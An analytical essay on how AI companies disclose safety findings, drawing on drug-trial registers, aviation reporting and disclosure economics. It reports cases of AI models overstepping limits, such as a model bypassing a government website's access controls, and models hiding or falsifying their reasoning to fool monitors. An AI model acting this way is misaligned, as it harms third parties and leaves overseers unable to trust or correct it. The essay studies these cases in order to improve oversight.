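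The count depends even more on what is treated as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face is one incident, or 700 if each participating agent counts separately. The German wiki case is also one incident, or more than 15,000 if each edit counts. Axios's sources did not explain how they separated incidents, and nobody else can work it out without documents.

OpenAI's count of 19 cases is incomplete for other reasons. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) explains that most happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one June case that OpenAI rated "critical", a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, after questioning in its notes whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, so the company's checks could miss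 the behaviour.

On 6 October Altman said OpenAI would disclose more incidents, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). He could give that assurance only about incidents OpenAI had already found.

The Axios article noted that the total included both failed and successful attempts, and that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Its headline gave only the number, and within a day Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the figure was fuelling new calls for government action. The Instagram slide lost its qualification in much the same way. The Axios figure doesn't seem to have produced a bad rule, though, since the White House signed its accord only three days later and must have started negotiating it earlier.

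### Emails that only reporters have seen

The New York Times's article of 29 September was better supported. It reported that months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint, says the Times viewed the messages. The Times did not publish them, and the claim that OpenAI added no protections afterwards comes from unnamed workers.

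OpenAI admitted in its August report that its monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong, which supports part of the story. But without the emails, outsiders can't judge how specific the warnings were or whether they concerned the same tests. According to a summary in The Straits Times (2026), which carried the opening of the same article, OpenAI claimed to be committed to safety and to act promptly on reported problems.

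In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) predicted that the emails would be devastating in court and that the story would be "Exhibit One" if victims sued OpenAI. He compared it with the Ford Pinto case. If the newspaper's description is accurate, the emails are closer to Ford's crash tests than to its famous memo, since they concern the product that later failed and a precaution the company could have taken. People could eventually correct the myth about the Pinto memo because its calculations were public, but outsiders can't check the OpenAI emails in the same way until somebody publishes them or a court orders the company to hand them over.

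In November, Reuters reported, citing five unnamed people, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The report, which AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), followed OpenAI's announcement that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. It suggests a long history of weak security, though protecting a company from spies is different from keeping its models inside a sandbox.

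### Three researchers lose their jobs

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say which policies they had broken or how.

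The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, which had reported that OpenAI was working on models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs.

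Korbak and Balesni each also described a separate dispute. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its rules during the investigation, and he tried to follow them. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he checked with his managers, believed senior staff supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

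In Wang's case, an executive had given her access to an email inbox for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Both accounts could be partly true. Staff can break a written rule that colleagues have long treated loosely, and a company is entitled to protect secrets even when the person sharing them means well. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time, and OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the policies and their dates. The researchers' account is more detailed but one-sided, and OpenAI may be withholding details for legal reasons or to protect the people involved.

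Whatever the reason for the firings, they could make other employees more cautious. The researchers say former colleagues have become afraid to speak and to work with outside experts as they used to. An employee who can't tell what the three did wrong may decide it is safest not to talk to METR at all. California's SB 53 would probably not protect such conversations, since METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

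This is some of the best recent support for the view that exposure makes companies more secretive, but it is far from proof. The letter is testimony from people with a grievance, and no one has counted the conversations that stopped. OpenAI also kept publishing cases after the firings. Before the firings, 394 of its employees had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that open disagreement had been fairly normal.

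Outside investigators also worry about losing access. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but even a report that a company has asked for may be gentler than one by investigators who don't need to be invited back.

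Insiders kept talking to reporters. In a second *Scoop*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees now thought the companies' strongest unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Some sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Others thought the companies should stop training new models.

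OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

With that many sources, people inside both companies are probably seriously worried. The article is much weaker evidence that the models are beyond control, because it cites no documents and the sources disagree about whether the problem can be fixed. The sources may also be more worried than the colleagues who stayed silent. The companies' own tests of these models would be better evidence, but the people who have seen the results are describing them anonymously.

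## Does planned disclosure do better than a leak?

OpenAI explained its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after the attack was public. Planned disclosure is stricter because a company publishes its risk findings under rules set in advance, so it can't wait to see whether a result is embarrassing before deciding whether to publish it.

An old argument in economics implies that companies shouldn't need such rules, because their customers' suspicions would make them publish anyway.

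### Why silence should give a company away

Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers should expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar conclusion the same year in a paper on warranties. If buyers think this way, almost every company ends up disclosing.

Suppose three companies sell a similar medical device. Buyers who knew each company's safety findings would pay $90 for A's device, $60 for B's and $30 for C's. A company can publish its findings or keep quiet, but it can't lie about them. If all three keep quiet, buyers can't tell the devices apart and will pay the average, $60, for any of them.

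| Companies still silent | What buyers pay a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | $60 | A, whose device is worth $90 |
| B and C | $45 | B, whose device is worth $60 |
| C | $30 | Nobody |

A publishes first. Buyers then know that the two silent companies' devices are worth only $45 on average, so B publishes too. Everyone can now identify C as the worst, so it gains nothing from staying silent. Economists call this unravelling.

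This holds only under demanding conditions, one of which is that publishing is cheap. If it cost each company $20 in bad press and legal fees, A would still publish, since it would get $70 instead of $60 for staying silent. But B would stay silent, since publishing would leave it with $40 instead of $45.

Buyers also have to know that the company has findings to publish. Suppose each company has only a 50% chance of having studied its device, and buyers can't tell which ones have. A silent company might then be an A that never did the research. The average value of a silent company's device is $52.50, so a company that has discovered it is a C can stay silent, pass for one that never did the research, and charge $22.50 more than its device is worth. Facebook was in a similar position in 2019, when few outsiders knew that it had asked teenage girls about body image.

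### Readers are too kind to silence

The argument also assumes that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* In their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or show nothing, but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal it, and receivers should guess 1 when shown nothing.

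Senders revealed the high numbers but hid low ones. When a number was hidden, many receivers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high. Senders predicted this accurately on average, so hiding a low number was a sensible choice. Receivers did better when they got repeated feedback on the true numbers. Customers of a drug company or a social media app rarely get such feedback, because years may pass before they learn what the company withheld, if they ever do.

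Shoppers have made the same mistake with food. Alan Mathios found in 2000 that, before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, makers of low-fat salad dressings labelled them voluntarily and most makers of fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share once every bottle had to carry a label, so some buyers had evidently not realised that a missing label probably meant a fattier dressing.

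A voluntary scheme for safety findings will therefore tend to collect favorable ones. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, argues that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company discloses nothing. That might work when a label is missing from a bottle, but it is much harder when customers don't know that a study exists.

### Telling your own bad news first

A company might still disclose bad news if the public is more forgiving when it hears the news from the company than from a leak. Trial lawyers call this tactic "stealing thunder". A lawyer who reveals a client's weak point before the other side does may reduce its impact on the jury.

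*Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three experiments with Dutch students on companies that disclose their own problems. In the first, 65 students read about an invented drug maker whose cholesterol pill could cause headaches. Some read that the company had called a press conference to announce the problem, and others that an outside agency had discovered it. When then offered a free health check from the same company, 59% of those who had read about the press conference ordered it, compared with 13% of those who had read about the agency.

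The later experiments, with 71 and 74 students, were about a chemical spill in the Rhine and an insurer that had wrongly refused claims. Confessing made a company seem more trustworthy if the students had also read that it had a poor record, but it made no difference who broke the news if the company had a good reputation.

A 46-percentage-point gap is suspiciously large to get from changing a few sentences, and larger samples have produced much smaller effects. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) pooled six of their own experiments with 1,573 Canadian and Spanish undergraduates. The wrongdoer was either a fictional politician who had accepted a banned donation or a doctor whose patient had been harmed. In the main experiment, students rated the politician's trustworthiness at 4.75 out of 9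 if he confessed and 3.76 if a committee exposed him.

Across all six experiments, confessing had a correlation of 0.13 with ratings of trustworthiness, 0.09 with credibility and 0.08 with expertise, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Even the largest of these accounts for less than 2% of the differences in people's ratings. The drug company result is equivalent to a correlation of nearly 0.5. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues included all their experiments, even those that had found little, so their figures are probably closer to the truth. Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of the whole literature, and these pooled results are the closest substitute.

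When the wrongdoer also explained why he had come forward, or how he had found the problem, trustworthiness rose by a further 0.13, about as much as it rose from the confession itself. Giving both explanations did not help more than giving one.

All these experiments compare a confession with certain exposure, but a real company can hope that nobody will find out. This weakness matters more than the use of students and invented wrongdoers. If exposure would lower trust by ten points and confession by eight, confessing would lose less trust on average only when the chance of exposure is above 80%. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that denial may work better than confession when the accusation is weak.

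Studies of product recalls provide evidence from real companies, but they measure share prices rather than trust. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) found that shares fell further when a company recalled a product proactively than when it was more passive. They think investors took prompt action as a sign of large losses to come. In *Stock market reaction to product-harm crisis response strategies*, Zheng, Yang and Chen studied Chinese cases from 2015 to 2021 and also found that passive companies did better with investors when a problem first came out.

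Over a longer period, the result may reverse. MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value* summarises a study of 280 recalls that found voluntary recalls among the best choices for long-term value, though the companies that volunteered may have been better run. The studies' findings are compatible, because a company can lose value in the week of an honest announcement and recover it over several years, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's share price may not want to wait.

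### Reports that stay inside the company

Staff who find a danger usually tell someone at work before they tell a journalist. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines what happens to companies that receive many such reports. It uses records from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for companies, covering nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. American law has required public companies to have a reporting system since 2002, but it doesn't require anyone to use the system.

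Most reports had little to do with dangerous products. About 55% were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% were about dishonest business practices, and 8% were about workplace safety. Less than 1% were about accounting, the subject the law had required the systems to cover.

Companies with more reports to their internal hotlines later faced fewer major lawsuits and smaller government fines. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of an earlier version on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Stubben and Welch compared companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one with a busier hotline than five-sixths of the rest. The company with the busier hotline had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the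 differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

Stubben and Welch suggest that reports help managers fix problems before anyone sues. Serious misconduct should produce both more reports and more lawsuits, so the link they found between more reports and fewer lawsuits supports this reading. But good management could explain the link just as well. A company that treats its staff fairly may encourage them to use the hotline and also give people fewer reasons to sue. In the earlier version of their paper, companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, which fits that explanation. Stubben and Welch also couldn't read the text of the reports, so they couldn't show that a particular warning had prevented a lawsuit.

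For companies worried about leaks, the more useful finding may be that heavier hotline use was not associated with more reports to regulators. This gives managers little reason to fear that encouraging staff to speak up will lead them to report outside the company. Some managers fear instead that a court will one day order them to hand over the hotline's records.

### The paroxetine memo and the trial registers

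Partly because of a leak, medicine has gone further than any other field in making companies announce a study before they know its result.

In 1998, staff at SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), wrote a memo about two trials that had not shown that the antidepressant paroxetine worked in adolescents. According to the memo, saying so in the official drug information would be "commercially unacceptable" because it would damage the drug's image. The Canadian Medical Association Journal reported on a leaked copy in March 2004.

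In June, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud, alleging that it had carried out at least five studies of the drug in children and published only one. GSK settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. In September, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish new trials only if the researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register, rose from about 13,000 to almost 23,000 between May and October 2005, as the editors' deadlines passed.

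The FDA Amendments Act, which President Bush signed in September 2007, required sponsors to register most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required many sponsors to post their results within a year of finishing the main measurements, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for those that didn't.

The memo was only one cause of that law. Researchers had proposed trial registers in the 1980s, and ClinicalTrials.gov had opened in 2000 under an earlier act. British regulators had warned doctors against giving paroxetine to under-18s in June 2003, before the leak. Merck's withdrawal of its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 probably did more to persuade Congress that drug regulation needed reform. The leak most clearly affected the lawsuit, because Spitzer's complaint used the company's own words about controlling the release of its data.

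In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured how much the old system had hidden by comparing published reports on twelve antidepressants with the FDA's files on 74 trials. Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, they had left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as though they were positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. As in the game with secret numbers, companies held back bad results, and readers couldn't tell how many were missing.

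Registration deals with that problem. Once a company registers a trial, anyone can see that a result is due and notice if it never arrives. Registration also makes it harder to change the question after seeing the answer. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by the US government. They found a significant benefit in 57% of the trials published before 2000, but in only 8% of those published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. The drop is striking, although 55 trials is a small number and other research practices were changing too.

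Compliance with the law has been poor. Monique Anderson and colleagues (2015) identified 13,327 trials that were probably subject to the 2007 Act and ended between 2008 and 2012. Only 13.4% had posted results within a year, and 38.3% had done so by September 2013. The government clarified the rules in 2017, and Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) then checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under them. Of these, 40.9% had met the deadline and 63.8% had posted results at some point. Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance only in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the Act.

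Even partial compliance can let outsiders investigate a possible danger without anyone inside the company having to leak the results. In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of GSK's diabetes drug Avandia and found a 43% increase in the odds of a heart attack. Many of those trials were unpublished, and Nissen found them in the register GSK set up after the paroxetine lawsuit. A later trial raised doubts about the heart attack figure, and the FDA eventually lifted most of the restrictions it had placed on the drug.

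### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to other airlines.

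The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the reports.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew about anything that seemed unsafe, including their own errors. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the person who sent it. They then date-stamp and return the part of the form that has the person's name on it, and remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

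The date-stamped slip is worth keeping. If the FAA later discovers that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension on a pilot who meets these conditions:

- the pilot sent the report within ten days
- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years

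The FAA's rules also bar it from using the reports themselves as evidence, unless they concern an accident or a crime. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes on to investigators with the names attached.

People have sent in around two million reports, which suggests that they trust the arrangement, but the number is weaker evidence about safety. NASA warns that people choose whether to report and that it does not verify most of what they write, so nobody can use the database to calculate how often something happens. A rise in reports of planes at the wrong altitude may mean more errors, or only that more pilots have heard about the protection. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but over the same decades airlines installed collision and terrain alarms and changed how they train crews. No comparable country went without these other improvements, so a comparison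 between countries cannot show what the reports achieved by themselves.

Collecting warnings also does nothing unless someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In records from roughly the previous three years, investigators found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner had come close together there. In 85 of them, the two had been within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Pilots had also described such encounters in voluntary reports. Officials had this information, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

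### Good publicity and borrowed immunity

Research gives some grounds for suspecting that self-disclosure can be public relations. Self-disclosure, or stealing thunder, worked in *Weathering the crisis* (2016) when readers were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) collected opinions from 286 Koreans, some of whom saw the tactic as selfish. More worryingly, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found that a confession with an explanation improved a wrongdoer's reputation whether or not he had done anything to repair the harm. A company could therefore earn trust with a well-written statement without fixing the product.

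A company's motive matters less if it can't choose what to publish. GSK was free to publish its most favorable study of paroxetine in adolescents and withhold others, but when a company must register every trial in advance, readers can see which results are missing. The company may still describe a bad result in reassuring language, but readers can compare that language with the result, which they couldn't do with the studies GSK withheld.

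*How to tell the crisis* notes that companies often hesitate to disclose wrongdoing because they fear the legal and social consequences. A promise of lenient treatment removes some of that fear, but it may also remove a reason to be careful. The pilots' system limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations and accidents, and by giving repeat offenders no protection. It also protects individuals, who gain little from flying badly and may die if they do. A regulator takes a greater risk in making the same promise to a company, because a company can save money by neglecting safety.

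The FAA runs a separate programme for airlines, which can avoid fines if they disclose a violation, stop it at once and fix the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 of its planes. It told the FAA it had stopped the violation, but kept flying the planes for another eight days, on 1,451 flights, and an FAA supervisor knew. Inspections later found cracks in six of the planes. Southwest no longer qualified for leniency under the programme's terms because it had kept flying them. It paid $7.5 million in 2009, after two FAA inspectors had taken the matter to Congress.

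## How AI companies should design disclosure

The FAA could deny Southwest leniency because it had set the conditions for leniency in advance. AI companies mostly decide what to disclose after they know what they have found, as OpenAI did when it chose which cases of its agents' misbehavior to write up. A better scheme would have a company commit to what it will disclose before it runs a test, and would let someone outside the company notice if it backed out.

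### The legal minimum

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits, though Lau and colleagues note that California now requires outside child safety audits of companion chatbots.

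What counts as an incident matters more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI could have argued that no deadline applied. The 15 days also run from discovery, which helps little when a company takes months to notice what its agents did. A company that wants to do more than the minimum should also report near misses and count the days from when staff first see signs of trouble.

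An annual audit is slow compared with how quickly these events unfolded. The whole episode, from the agents' first message board in May 2026 to OpenAI's full account in August, could have happened between two audits.

### Publish on a fixed date, launch or no launch

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, but those summaries are exempt from California's public records law. If a company never releases a model, as happened recently with OpenAI's abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, the public may never get a report on it.

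Including unreleased models can also change an assessment of a company's progress. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress had not really changed, but that this was much harder to argue once the internal models were included. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, singles out the date a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff as one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment.

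That date is a better trigger for disclosure than a launch. A company could publish its risk findings every three months, covering every model that most of its staff could use during the period, and publish early if a launch came sooner. Anthropic already comes fairly close. It issued risk reports in February and August 2026 that partly covered internal use.

A fixed publication date will sometimes fall when researchers are halfway through a study or engineers haven't yet fixed a flaw. The report can then list the study as unfinished and give a date for the result. Companies will find it harder to keep rivals from learning roughly how far along they are. Leaving out a model's size and training methods reveals less, but rivals will still learn something, and the company has to accept that.

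### Register the tests that decide something

A company that can run ten tests and publish three will usually look safer than it is. Medicine dealt with this problem by making companies register trials before they knew the results. AI developers publish frameworks describing the dangers they look for, but if a developer makes only a general promise to test for hacking ability, readers don't know which test to expect or when it is missing.

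OpenAI's agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research is closer to registration. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Because OpenAI announced these claims before Apollo had any results, readers will notice if the final reports omit one.

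AI researchers have a stronger case against registration than drug companies do. They change their tests weekly and find many of the worst problems by accident. If a public description of a test ends up in a model's training data, the model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

The register of planned tests should cover only those whose results affect a decision, such as whether to continue training or release a model. The public would see a number, a short title and a due date. An outside assessor would hold the full plan, including how many runs the researchers will do and what result would worry them. The company would also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. When the plan comes out, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that it is the original.

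Researchers could still explore freely, as long as they labelled the results exploratory. If a manager cancelled a registered test, the entry would stay, with the reason and the manager's position. The assessor should also be able to propose tests, and the company should have to record any it refused. If an assessor had also proposed the research on children that Cayce Savage says Meta blocked, this rule would have required Meta to record its refusal.

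### Print the denominator in the same sentence

Facebook's "one in three teen girls" headline would have been harder to quote misleadingly if it had said that fewer than 50 of about 150 girls with a body image problem thought Instagram made it worse. Anyone who wanted to repeat only the alarming part would have had to remove the numbers themselves.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a subtler example. According to Brinsa, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it left readers much more confident than Anthropic was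 that the speed-up was below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A simple rule would have prevented this, namely that the public version must give the same central estimate and range as the private one.

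Researchers should also include the interpretation they reject and their reasons for rejecting it. METR did something close to this in its main assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' were.

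A survey can produce a precise number from a poor question. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Publishing the questionnaire would let outsiders spot problems with the questions.

All this makes reports longer and gives critics more to quote. A hostile lawyer will read the rejected interpretation to a jury as though the company believed it. Journalists may leave out the denominator anyway, as many did with the Instagram survey. But a company that has already published the full sentence can point to it the same day, which Facebook could not do.

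### Let lawyers comment, but not decide

The AI companies have not published rules on what their lawyers may do to safety research, so outsiders can't tell whether lawyers are steering it, as lawyers did at the tobacco companies and, according to former researchers, at Meta.

A workable rule would give lawyers five working days to comment in writing on a draft. They could correct a factual error, protect someone's privacy or object to a conclusion the data didn't support. They could not cancel a registered test, change its question or delay publication of its results. The researchers would decide which comments to accept, and the assessor would keep the drafts from before and after the lawyers' review. Advice about the company's liability would go in a separate memo, which could stay privileged.

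Companies have good reason to resist letting their safety researchers publish freely. The March 2026 verdicts against Meta showed that juries can hold a company's own research against it, and a developer that lets its scientists publish while its rivals don't will give plaintiffs more evidence than its rivals do. American evidence rules already stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, but many courts still admit the study that led to the repair. Legislators could extend the protection to studies, but a company might then publish evidence of a danger, do nothing about it and be safer in court than before. It would be wiser to protect a study only if the company fixes the dangers it finds.

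### What staff may say, during the job and after it

Exit contracts are the easiest part. A company should not ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and should never make their equity depend on such a promise. It can still protect trade secrets with an ordinary confidentiality agreement. OpenAI dropped its restrictive terms in 2024, and SB 53 bars contracts that prevent certain reports to the authorities, but neither lets people outside a company check what its staff are signing now. A company could let them check by publishing its standard exit contract.

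Sometimes an employee wants both sides to promise silence, for instance to settle a harassment claim without years of gossip. The rule could allow such promises in individual settlements, as long as they didn't cover the safety of the company's products.

Rules for current staff are harder to write. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information, Korbak and colleagues asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The document could be short:

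- Staff may discuss published work, test methods and their own opinions about risk without asking.
- They need permission to share unpublished results or details of unreleased models, and a named person must answer within two working days.
- They may never share model weights, customers' data or working attack code.
- A new restriction applies only from the day the company announces it.

The danger is that managers will put nearly everything in the second or third group. Korbak and colleagues also want fast, trusting conversations with outside experts, and two days is a long time in an emergency. For incident investigations, the company could give the assessor's named contact permission in advance. It could also borrow from the pilots' reporting system and agree not to dismiss anyone for an honest first mistake that they report promptly. This protection would not cover someone who deliberately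 sold secrets or leaked them to a rival.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Several parts of this scheme depend on an outside assessor, and METR's work at Anthropic is the best recent evidence of what such an assessor can do. According to Bot Mutiny, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

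Brinsa writes that METR got better access than it expected, but with limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

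METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

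Earlier redactions had been much less serious. Sato, a METR employee, listed on LessWrong the redactions from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. None of them affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of a risk report that METR reviewed in early 2026, but showed METR all five, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to the evaluators' conclusions.

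By November, readers could learn METR's verdict but could no longer follow most of the reasoning behind it. METR said this left them relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### Who should hold the black pen?

A British parliamentary committee challenged this arrangement within weeks. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the whole report or an explanation of each cut (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later, writing that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepting that the cuts made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day that this might justify withholding the evidence from the public,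 but not from a committee that would keep it confidential (Byrne, 2026, letter of the same title). He asked for a private copy by 11 December.

White's argument is stronger than an ordinary plea for trade secrets. If AI is dangerous partly because it is improving so quickly, publishing a way to improve it faster would increase the danger. But a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its rivals would make the same argument, and nobody can tell the two motives apart without seeing the missing pages. Byrne has the better argument about confidential access, though that doesn't mean every legislature in the world should get a copy, since each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company instead.

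The company should propose each cut to the assessor's report and give a reason, and the assessor should be free to object. Neither should decide alone, because the company benefits from cutting embarrassing evidence and the assessor may not recognise a detail that would help a competitor. A referee whom both sides had chosen before the work began would settle disputes within a week. Embarrassment would never be a valid reason for a cut. A government body with the power to act, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would get the uncut report in confidence.

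The assessor should always be free to state what kind of thing was removed, roughly how much, and whether it made the risk look higher or lower. SB 53 has a weaker version of this rule. A developer that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must describe the nature of the cut and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. That duty doesn't extend to an outside assessor's report.

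The OpenAI terms for Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes improve on Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. A more worrying clause bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having one engineer's guess reported as fact. It also lets the company block an accurate warning by declining to confirm it, though Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined. Setting a deadline for OpenAI's answer and requiring a written reason for any refusal would make it harder for the company to use the clause to stall.

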